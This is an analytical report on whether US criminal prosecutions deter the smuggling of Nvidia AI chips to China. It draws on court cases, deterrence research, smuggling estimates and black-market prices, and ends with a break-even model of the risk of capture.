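Some accounts also say that Sun must cooperate with prosecutors. He pleaded guilty as part of a deal, but the terms of any cooperation remain undisclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Judges usually wait to sentence cooperating witnesses until they have testified, so the timing is consistent with cooperation but doesn't prove it.

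Judge Edgardo Ramos first set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so some reports still give November. At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for documents in a criminal investigation. The trial moved to March 2027 because the company's response could produce material that helps the defence, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*.

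Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. On the day of the arrests, the company put its two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun (Supermicro, 2026). Its independent directors then investigated and said in August that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Super Micro also dismissed or disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies.

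In an earlier internal review, in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of evasion, although the alleged scheme was already running (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The company took action against its sales staff only after its co-founder was arrested. This supports the claim that arrests change how firms behave, but only for the firm with the strongest reason to react. Whether Super Micro's competitors also became stricter is unknown.

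### What stopped the shipments

In the Thailand case, a supplier's compliance checks stopped both orders long before prosecutors charged the three men. Of the criminal cases, this one best supports the gatekeeper view, because the checks cost the government almost nothing and worked before any chips had moved.

Despite the checks, the men allegedly tried a second time. A refused customer can also take the same false papers to a less careful seller. Unlike a supplier, prosecutors can stop the men from looking for another seller by charging them with conspiracy, even though nothing was delivered.

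Super Micro also had compliance staff who noticed suspicious orders, but the servers allegedly shipped anyway. If prosecutors are right, the difference was that insiders there had enough authority to get a hold lifted. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that suppliers' checks work best against outsiders, and that the threat of prison may be most useful against executives who could override those checks.

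In Tampa and Houston, agents stopped shipments while the alleged schemes were still going on, so the investigations prevented some diversion whether or not the arrests deterred anyone. These seizures are the most certain benefit of the prosecutions so far, but the Houston seizures were worth only about a tenth as much as the Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025.

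### How long the cases took

Announcing the Super Micro charges, US Attorney Jay Clayton said that such crimes must be "met with swift action otherwise the law is meaningless". That case began 29 months after the scheme allegedly started. Apart from Hsu's, every case in the table with known dates took about two years or more, and the ALX case took almost three.

These figures depend on when prosecutors think a scheme began. Freifeld dates the start of the Super Micro scheme to about 2024, while AsiaOne dates it several months earlier, to about October 2023. The lag is also shorter when measured from a particular shipment. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun about ten months after the spring 2025 deliveries.

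Even ten months is a long time in this trade. Chinese customers could have been using those servers from the summer of 2025, and arresting the senders does not bring the servers back. If the court keeps to its timetable, it will sentence Sun almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. Until then, other diverters can see the maximum penalties in press releases but have few sentences from which to judge their own risk.

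### Did anyone stop?

Several defendants allegedly carried on after the government gave them reason to worry. Hsu's offence continued for about three months after BIS seized the shipment in Atlanta. When the authorities detained other equipment, Yuan allegedly led discussions about what story his company could tell to get it back. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong covers conduct from November 2023 "to present", meaning December 2025, and the Justice Department's (2025) complaint against Yuan also covers conduct "to present". Both periods extend more than six months beyond Hsu's arrest.

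The Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers for the Commerce inspection in December 2025, after prosecutors had announced the ALX and Tampa cases. This suggests that those arrests did not quickly frighten the trade, since people handling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers should have been among the first to notice them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The court papers in Hsu's case stayed sealed until December 2025, so between May and December his arrest could deter only his associates and anyone they told. "To present" is also routine wording in a complaint, and it may cover attempts to recover or hide goods as well as new exports.

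By the time of the December inspection, the servers were already gone and the defendants were allegedly trying to hide what they had done. News of other arrests gives people in that position more reason to stage a deception, even if it has also persuaded them to stop shipping servers. Prosecutors have not publicly given a figure for any diversion to China by the Super Micro defendants after mid-May 2025. The defendants may have stopped then, or prosecutors may have chosen the period for which they had the best evidence.

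Court records also leave out careful diverters who are still in business and people who turned down orders. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same route in four federal cases, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) likewise describes Southeast Asian transit points and apparently legitimate companies. Most diverters may use that route, but agents who have learned to recognise it will also find more cases of the same kind and miss people who use other methods.

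The long lags between the start of a scheme and an arrest will also make recent diversion look rarer than it is. If every scheme took 29 months to produce an arrest, as the Super Micro one did, the schemes that agents expose in December 2026 would have begun in July 2024, before any of these prosecutions. A scheme that began in March 2026, in the week of the Super Micro arrests, would come to light only in August 2028. In reality the lags vary, and agents may catch some newer diverters within months, as they caught Hsu. But for now, those quick cases are the only ones from recent months that can appear in court.

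In about 2028, researchers could make a fairer comparison of the number and size of schemes that began before and after March 2026, allowing for the growth in BIS's staff. If the later schemes were as numerous and as large, that would seriously weaken the case for deterrence. A fall would be harder to interpret, because lawful H200 sales may have met some of the demand by then, and smugglers may have found methods that agents do not yet recognise.

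## What deterrence research finds about arrest and punishment

The chip cases are too recent to show whether arrests reduce diversion, but researchers have studied the same question about other crimes for decades. Most have concluded that a higher chance of capture deters people more than a longer sentence does. Much of their evidence comes from street crime, which has little in common with shipping servers through Malaysia. Studies of insider trading offer a closer comparison.

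### Becker's model of crime

Most of this research starts from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 and reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In the model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility of spending the same time and money on something else. Expected utility averages how well off the person would be with and without a conviction, weighted by the chance of each:

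expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U measures how much the person values a given amount.

Suppose a deal pays $1 million and a conviction would cost the offender the equivalent of $5 million. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will accept the deal if the chance of conviction is below 20 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the government can deter this person by more than doubling either the chance or the punishment.

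In this model, whether a government should hire more agents or lengthen sentences depends on how offenders feel about risk. When the average loss is the same, cautious people fear a small chance of ruin more than a larger chance of a moderate loss, while people who like risk prefer the small chance of ruin. Becker showed that harsher punishment therefore deters cautious people more than a higher chance of conviction does, and that the reverse is true for people who like risk. Judges generally believed that the chance of conviction matters more, which in this model implies that offenders like risk.

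Prison complicates the calculation because people serve a sentence over many years. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, considered an offender who faces a 50 percent chance of ten years in prison and calculated the effect of raising either the sentence or the chance by a fifth. The table gives the expected suffering in each case. The units are arbitrary, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

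| How the offender sees prison | 50% chance of 10 years | 50% chance of 12 years | 60% chance of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year is equally bad | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Each year is worse than the one before | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| The first year is far worse than the rest | 145 | 155 | 174 |
| Every year is equally bad, but distant years count for less | 22.3 | 23.3 | 26.8 |

The third row may describe company executives well. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the stigma of prison, which lowers a person's earnings and status, may come mainly from having been in prison at all. The fourth row describes people who discount the future. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only 62 percent more severe to them.

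Discounting also weakens a punishment that comes late, as Sun's will in the Super Micro case. At the same 10 percent rate, a sentence that starts four years after the offence weighs about a third less than one that starts immediately. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the research, that some people would rather get a prison term over with, so the effect of delay is uncertain.

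Forfeiture is another reason why the chance of conviction may matter more than the size of the penalty. Becker assumed that offenders keep their gains even if they are convicted. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, dropped that assumption. Suppose an offence earns $10 million, and a convicted offender loses all of it and pays a $10 million fine. With a 10 percent chance of conviction, the offence is worth $8 million on average. Raising the fine by half cuts that to $7.5 million, but raising the chance of conviction by half cuts it to $7 million, because the offender then loses the profit more often as well as paying the fine more often. Even cautious offenders may therefore respond more to the chance of conviction. This applies to chip diverters only if American courts can confiscate the money.

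### Certainty against severity

Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s compared American states and found less crime where prison was more likely, but no consistent effect of longer sentences. Durlauf and Nagin explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (2009) that those comparisons are unreliable, partly because crime also affects punishment, for instance when a crime wave overloads the courts. Errors in crime statistics also create a false pattern. If the police in one state fail to record many crimes, that state will appear to have both little crime and a high rate of imprisonment per crime.

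Studies in the 1990s that followed states over time estimated that a 10 percent rise in the number of prisoners reduced crime by 0 to 4 percent. One reviewer thought 1.5 to 2 percent most plausible. Durlauf and Nagin doubt that even this range is useful, because it combines deterrence with the crime prevented by locking offenders up, and doesn't separate the chance of prison from the length of the sentence.

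Newer studies examine sudden changes in the law or in policing. Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing:

- In California, people with two convictions for serious felonies faced 25 years or more for a third. Police arrested them about 20 percent less often than similar people who had narrowly avoided a second such conviction.
- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over cases against felons caught with guns, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Gun homicides did not fall as a result.
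- In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the adult age thought their chance of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.
- In a randomised trial, people with overdue court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail, even for a short time.

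Nagin infers that the prospect of some time in jail deters people, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little or no deterrence. Even in California, the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have. American law already allows 20 years for diverting chips, so raising the maximum would probably achieve little.

The evidence on policing is stronger. When terrorism alerts increased the number of police around the National Mall in Washington by about half, crime there fell significantly. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime places cut crime calls to the police by 6 to 13 percent. Seven of nine evaluations of similar programmes found significant reductions in crime, and none found that a large amount of crime had moved to nearby streets.

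Nagin thinks patrols work mainly because officers act as "sentinels", whose presence makes a crime look too risky to attempt. He finds little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. Prosecutors act only after the crime, so the best research on the certainty of being caught supports chip prosecutions only indirectly. In the chip trade, the closest equivalents to patrol officers are inspectors who visit data centres and compliance officers who question orders.

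Fraud may not rise much even when ordinary policing stops. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force. According to Nagin, robberies rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Chip diversion resembles fraud because it depends on false documents and officers on the street would rarely notice it.

Arrest may also matter more for deterrence than what follows it. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises Nagin's 2013 review, reports no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely, though few researchers have tested those stages separately. Nagin's explanation is that arrest has consequences of its own, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of a career. Liaw and Chang, the two Super Micro employees, had not been convicted of anything when the company put them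 on leave.

Economists have reached similar conclusions. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better lawful jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. More recently, Jennifer Doleac has drawn attention to a Danish policy of collecting DNA from people charged with felonies, which made capture more likely without lengthening sentences. According to Washington Monthly, the policy cut their later convictions by 42 percent. That figure may understate the deterrent effect, because DNA records also make it easier to convict those who reoffend.

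### The case for severity

*Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, by Mendes and McDonald, argues that studies finding no effect of severity used the wrong statistics. If severity had no effect, arresting people and sending them home would deter as well as arresting them and sending them to prison, which the paper considers absurd. In Becker's model, the expected punishment is the chance of arrest multiplied by the chance of conviction after arrest and the length of the sentence. With a 40 percent chance of arrest, a 50 percent chance of conviction after arrest and a ten-year sentence, the expected punishment is two years in prison. If any of the three is zero, so is the expected punishment. Many studies instead treated the three as separate influences and added up their effects.

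Mendes and McDonald collected 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Of the analyses that multiplied the three factors together, 15 found that severity deterred crime and nine did not. Almost none of the analyses that added the factors found an effect of severity. Mendes and McDonald also reanalysed data on about 30 American states in 1970, which other researchers had used to argue that sentence length made no difference. When they multiplied the factors, longer sentences were associated with fewer robberies and burglaries, though the result for larceny depended on the exact method.

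This reanalysis compares states in a single year, so it has the weakness Durlauf and Nagin describe: it cannot show whether punishment reduced crime or crime changed punishment. Mendes and McDonald checked whether errors in the crime counts explained their result and concluded that they did not. But the studies of sudden legal changes in California, Richmond and Florida are better suited to separating cause from effect, and they found that severity had little or no effect.

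The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nagin accepts that an arrest must lead to something unpleasant to deter anyone, but says the consequence need not be "draconian". Mendes and McDonald show at most that severity matters on average, not that extending a prison sentence from 20 years to 21 deters more people.

*Getting Deterrence Right*, a 2025 Cambridge University Press book by the criminologist Dan Mears and a co-author, argues that researchers have wrongly studied the certainty, severity and speed of punishment one at a time. It suggests that severe penalties may achieve little when the chance of punishment is low. If agents rarely catch people who divert chips, this is a reason to doubt that long maximum sentences deter diversion.

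### The risk that offenders perceive

Someone considering a crime has to guess the odds of being caught. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed studies that compare people's own estimates of the chance of punishment with their behaviour. People who think punishment is more likely tend to break fewer rules, but the link is usually weak. In one study, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

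Publicity can raise the perceived risk of arrest without changing the real one. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown that at first reduced drunk driving. Drivers gradually realised that the police still caught few people, and drunk driving returned to its old level. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman found a similar pattern in a 1990 review of police crackdowns of many kinds. Most reduced offending at first, but the effect often faded while the crackdown was still running. In some cases, offending stayed lower for a while after the police had left, presumably because offenders did not yet know that the risk had fallen. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from one target to another.

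One widely publicised arrest should have a similar effect on the chip trade. Brokers would probably be more careful for some months, then return to their earlier habits if nothing happened to the people they deal with. They may learn the real odds of being caught faster than drivers do, since they hear from customers and suppliers whether other people's shipments arrive. Prosecutors could keep the perceived risk high by announcing new cases before the effect of the last one wears off. They have announced chip cases at least every seven months since August 2025.

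Researchers disagree about how much a small change in perceived risk deters people when that risk is low. Tyler cites an estimate that the threat of punishment has little or no effect until people think the chance of being punished is about 30 percent. But Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) reports an argument from the economic literature that even a small increase from a very low level could have a large effect, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. If the 30 percent threshold is right and applies to chip diverters, a handful of prosecutions a year is unlikely to deter them. Neither idea has been tested on people who plan crimes for a living, and a single threshold seems implausible for crimes whose profits vary so much.

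### Insider trading and white-collar crime

Insider traders buy or sell shares using confidential information, such as news of a planned takeover. Like many alleged chip diverters, they are educated, have careers, act for money and can plan ahead. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates them and brings civil cases, while federal prosecutors bring criminal ones.

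Researchers can estimate undetected insider trading from share prices, which tend to rise before good news is announced if insiders have been buying. Undetected smuggling is much harder to estimate. Del Guercio, Odders-White and Ready (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Enforcement Intensity*, found that these early price movements were smaller when the SEC had more resources for enforcement. This suggests that enforcement deters people who never appear in court. However, the SEC's resources may have grown at times when insider trading was falling for other reasons.

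*Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) separates cause from effect better by examining two events that changed traders' legal risk. It covers more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC investigations. In 2014 an appeals court narrowed the law, which mainly helped people who had received tips through social connections. Their trading volume then rose by about 31 percent of a standard deviation. The other event was the appointment of Preet Bharara, known for his aggressive pursuit of insider traders, as US attorney in Manhattan. During his tenure, a normalised measure of local traders' share of trading fell by 67 percent. The Manhattan US attorney's office is now prosecuting the Super Micro case.

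The traders under Bharara also acted on more valuable tips than traders elsewhere, which suggests that they gave up the less profitable opportunities. Prosecution might likewise stop small chip deals but not the most profitable ones. The sample includes only people who were investigated, so it leaves out anyone who stopped trading on tips altogether. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that their estimates therefore understate deterrence.

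*How SEC Enforcement Affects Insider Leakage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), by Sid Ghoshal, Martin Bengtzen and Stephen Roberts, examines how long deterrence lasts under an SEC rule that forbids companies to give information to selected investors first. Leaks before earnings announcements, as the study measured them, fell immediately after enforcement actions, and fell more if the SEC had been inactive for a long time. When the SEC used a stronger sanction than ever before, such as the first fine an insider had to pay personally, behaviour changed for about 24 months. That figure is a rough guide because there were only three such occasions, but the result fits Sherman's finding that deterrence fades.

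Enforcement seems to have the most effect on people close to the case. *The Deterrent Effect of Insider Trading Enforcement Actions*, by Robert Davidson and Christo Pirinsky, studied insiders who also held positions at other firms. After an enforcement action at one firm, they traded just as often at the others but traded fewer shares each time and made smaller abnormal profits. The effect was stronger when a fellow insider was convicted, so arrest is not the only thing that matters.

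People further away may react in the opposite way. Ahn, Jennings and Jia found that after the SEC announced a case, insiders at other firms in the same industry increased the value of their trades just before earnings announcements by 13 percent. The SEC rarely pursues two firms in the same industry in one year, so insiders apparently concluded that their own firms were unlikely to be next. Some of those trades may have been legal. A server maker's employees might similarly feel safer after an arrest at a competitor if they think BIS is too small to investigate both companies.

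Two other findings suggest that the certainty and severity of punishment matter for this group. *The factors affecting illegal insider trading in firms with violations of GAAP* (Florida Atlantic University, 2016) found that, among firms with accounting violations, a 10-point increase in the probability of SEC enforcement was associated with a $19 million drop in insiders' net share sales. The drop was larger after Congress increased criminal penalties and personal responsibility for executives in 2002. Other things also changed that year, after several large accounting scandals, so the penalties may not fully explain the difference.

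Weaker enforcement seems to increase white-collar crime. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the FBI moved agents from white-collar crime to counterterrorism, moving more from some regions than from others. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement*, used this difference as a natural experiment and found that fraud and insider trading rose more in the regions that lost more enforcement. Something similar may be happening now. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reports that the government moved about 25,000 federal agents to immigration enforcement in 2025, including FBI agents who had investigated white-collar crime. Chip cases may have kept their agents because they are a priority, but diverters who read about the shift could reasonably think their own risk had fallen.

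### Warning known offenders directly

In focused deterrence, the police warn likely offenders in person instead of waiting for news of an arrest to spread. In Boston in the 1990s, the police called members of violent youth gangs to meetings and told them that if any member committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang. This included prosecuting members for unrelated crimes such as drug dealing. Several other American cities copied the approach.

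Early evaluations found large effects, but later evaluations found smaller ones. Nagin cites a reassessment of a programme against drug markets in High Point, North Carolina, that estimated much smaller effects than the early results had suggested. These evaluations generally compare a city with its own past or with other cities, instead of choosing at random who receives the warning. Cities tend to start such programmes when violence is unusually high, so it might have fallen without them. The programmes also combine so many measures that nobody can be sure which ones worked.

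The randomised trial on unpaid fines is better evidence that a direct threat can work. The people in it were already known to the court, knew exactly what would happen if they didn't pay, and had an easy way to avoid it. American agents could create similar conditions for some people in the chip trade, for example by visiting a reseller who has placed several suspicious orders, explaining the penalties and saying that they will check where the next servers go. But the reseller might respond by hiding the destination more carefully, and a warning could alert someone under secret investigation. Agents also cannot warn the owners of front companies that have not been set up yet.

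### Which findings apply to chip diverters

Longer sentences may deter chip diverters more than they deter the people in most of the studies. According to the National Institute of Justice, severity has little effect on ordinary offenders partly because they know little about the penalties for particular crimes, but a broker who handles orders worth millions can ask a lawyer. Polinsky and Shavell also note that criminals seem to care less about the future than other people do, but someone who spends two years setting up a fake customer is probably more patient than a car thief. The difference between a two-year sentence and a ten-year one would therefore matter more to a diverter, even if the difference between 20 years and 40 would not.

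Arrest itself should deter executives, but it should have less effect on people who were recruited only to put their names on company papers. Tyler's conclusion that deterrence works better for crimes committed for money than for crimes of passion supports the officials' argument, but chip smuggling also brings much larger profits than insider trading. The median insider trader in Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's sample made about $95,000, far less than the value of the orders in the chip cases. If traders abandon less valuable opportunities first, chip smugglers may tolerate legal risks that would stop most insider traders.

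The insider-trading research also offers little evidence about people whom American police cannot arrest. Bharara could charge traders in Manhattan, where their colleagues could see the charges. A financier in China who never leaves the country may face almost no chance of arrest, and in Becker's model even a long sentence has almost no effect on someone so unlikely to be arrested.

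## A chip diverter's chance of being caught, set against the profit

In Becker's model, a diverter weighs the chance of conviction against the profit. Nobody has measured that chance in the chip trade. The nearest substitute is to compare the number of chips named in criminal charges with the number smugglers probably took into China, but estimates of the smuggled total vary widely. The profit is easier to estimate because Chinese traders advertise their prices.

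### How many chips reach China

Grunewald and Fist reached their estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and records the spread of results. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large batches directly from server makers or chip makers and passing some of the chips on to China. The researchers took most of their figures for the size and number of orders from press reports.

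They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers mentioned implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake, and the biggest dealers had little reason to advertise.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing, gives a later and more detailed estimate. It covers 2024 and 2025 together and counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing capacity of an H100 counts as two. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

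Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in public allegations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for exaggerated allegations, chips that may never have arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed, and got a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), allowed for buyers who bypass dealers, and got about 700,000.

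The export-side figure depends heavily on a guess that journalists and investigators have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch AI took that guess from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. The dealer-side figure depends on a handful of news reports, and fewer of them gave the number of dealers in 2025 than in 2024. The two results are close, but both ranges are so wide that this is only weak evidence that either figure is right.

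Other evidence points to large volumes without settling the total:

- Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the 2024 estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents.
- A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but customs offices also classify the same goods differently, and chips that enter China under a false description would not show up at all.
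- C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks that its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's figures, because 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 3 percent of the world's stock. Smuggled chips can still matter a great deal to Chinese AI developers even if they hardly affect Nvidia's sales.

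### What share of it prosecutors have reached

Epoch AI's list of allegations includes four American prosecutions: Super Micro, Hao Global, ALX Solutions and the Tampa property company. Together they involve about 144,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all in the Super Micro case. This assumes that all $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China. If only the $510 million worth that prosecutors have specified went there, and those servers were typical of the rest, the total falls to about 32,000. The table shows both totals as a share of the estimated smuggling.

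| Estimated smuggling, 2024–25 (H100-equivalents) | Share in American charges, all Super Micro servers counted | Share with only $510 million of Super Micro servers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 50% | 11% |
| 660,000 (median) | 22% | 5% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 9% | 2% |

After Epoch AI published its list, prosecutors charged Greg Lui in a case involving $300 million worth of servers. Adding that case would raise the 5 percent to about 7 percent, if the exports took place before 2026.

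These percentages are a poor measure of any one diverter's odds of being caught, because they are shares of chips rather than of diverters, and almost all of the chips come from a single case. Someone who has sent 50 servers to Shenzhen can infer little about their own risk from agents eventually uncovering a scheme involving thousands. The percentages will also rise as prosecutors bring cases over 2025 shipments, since most schemes have taken two years or more to reach court.

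Epoch AI calculated part of its total by dividing the known cases by an assumed detection rate of about 25 percent, so the prosecuted cases' shares of that total partly reflect that assumption. The dealer-side estimate of 700,000 avoids most of this problem and gives almost the same shares, 21 and 5 percent.

Suspected diversion can also be noticed without leading to an arrest. The biggest allegation on Epoch AI's list that has not led to American charges concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China. If many did, being exposed by journalists has so far harmed those responsible much less than an arrest would have.

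### What a smuggled chip earns

Smugglers' margins varied widely among the early deals that journalists uncovered. In one, about 2,000 chips cost roughly $50 million and sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 H100s cost $180 million and sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. Grunewald and Fist put the profit on three reported orders at about $140 million, more than double what BIS spent on all export enforcement in 2024. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge. American customers who buy through resellers also pay more than the manufacturer's price, which may be why smuggled chips did not look much more expensive than legal ones at the time.

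Restricted chips seemed plentiful in China in mid-2025. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* quoted a distributor who compared the trade to a seafood market and said, "There's no shortage." Sellers advertised the chips openly on Chinese social media because selling them is not illegal in China.

Black-market prices for Nvidia servers in China rose steeply in 2026. In June, traders told the Financial Times that the price of a server with eight B300 chips had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan (about $570,000), according to a report on the newspaper's findings by Taiwan's TechNews (*美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍*, 2026). Servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000 (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, 2026). By late November, B300 servers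 were being offered for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026).

Those multiples imply an American price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. If the reports describe similar servers, the Chinese price was close to the American one at the end of 2025, and the difference has since grown to about $2.8 million per server at the highest asking price. Some buyers will have paid less.

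Whatever the gap, no single person keeps all of it, because it has to pay everyone in the scheme and the dealer in China and cover failed shipments. Court papers give the value of the goods far more often than they show how the participants divided the profit. In the Thailand case, one defendant allegedly drafted a pitch in March 2024 that called the business "lucrative" and promised millions in profit per order, according to Gerut. He was trying to recruit partners, so he may have exaggerated. But even a $5 million profit would have been only about 3 percent of the $170 million order the group had allegedly placed the previous autumn.

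### Lawful sales of the H200

The government takes up to 25 percent of the revenue from the H200 sales to China that President Trump allowed in December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Smuggling the chips avoids this cost.

In February, Peters told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. In July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be about 100,000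 chips at $25,000 each, roughly what smugglers paid for an H100. But in November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and left further sales out of its forecast.

Two days later, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing records covering December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes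 that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived.

The approvals could have taken a lot of business from diverters, since 879,000 H200-class chips would provide more computing capacity than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. In practice, the lawful supply was small, late and short-lived. It also left demand for stronger chips intact, as B300 server prices kept rising while Nvidia was making its lawful sales. Companies requested 3.4 million chips, which also suggests strong demand, though some may have asked for more than they expected to get, and some applications may still have been pending.

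Lawful sales may also reduce the stigma of being prosecuted. Nagin's research suggests that arrest deters partly through disgrace, and people may feel less disgraced by selling something that the government allows companies to sell to Tencent. The Wire China notes that the president's H200 announcement overshadowed the Justice Department's news of Operation Gatekeeper. Democratic critics Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks have pointed out that the department had called the same chips "integral to modern military applications", according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data centre contractor Introl.

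Disclosures in November made the government look even less consistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Mast's committee adds that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

On the other hand, pharmacies lawfully sell opioids that dealers go to prison for selling, and few people think this makes drug dealing respectable. The conditions on chip export licences are meant to screen buyers and limit volume, and a diverter evades both. It is unclear how chip traders see this, but a broker looking for an excuse to divert chips has a better one now than in 2024.

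### The break-even chance of capture

Suppose a diverter gains G if a deal succeeds. If caught, the diverter forfeits the gain and also suffers a loss L, which covers prison, fines, legal costs and a ruined career. With a chance p of being caught, the deal is worth taking on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

and the two sides are equal when p = G / (G + L). Above that break-even chance, the deal is not worth taking on average.

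In an invented example, a diverter gains $2 million if not caught and suffers a loss they value at $10 million if caught. The break-even chance of being caught is 2 / 12, or about 17 percent. If Congress or the courts doubled the loss to $20 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 9 percent.

The chance of being caught grows as a diverter keeps shipping. If each shipment carries a 2 percent risk of capture, the chance of being caught at least once over 20 shipments is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. That is well above the 17 percent break-even chance, but smuggling may still be worthwhile because the gains also add up and the risk on each shipment is far below break-even.

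If a court can also seize past profits, the diverter has more to lose after each successful shipment. After 20 successful shipments in the example, capture would cost $40 million in past profits on top of the $10 million, and the break-even chance of capture for the next shipment would fall to about 4 percent. At a 2 percent risk per shipment, the diverter would do best to stop after 44 shipments, but about 59 percent of people following this plan would be caught before finishing it. A government could therefore catch most long-running diverters and still fail to discourage new ones from starting.

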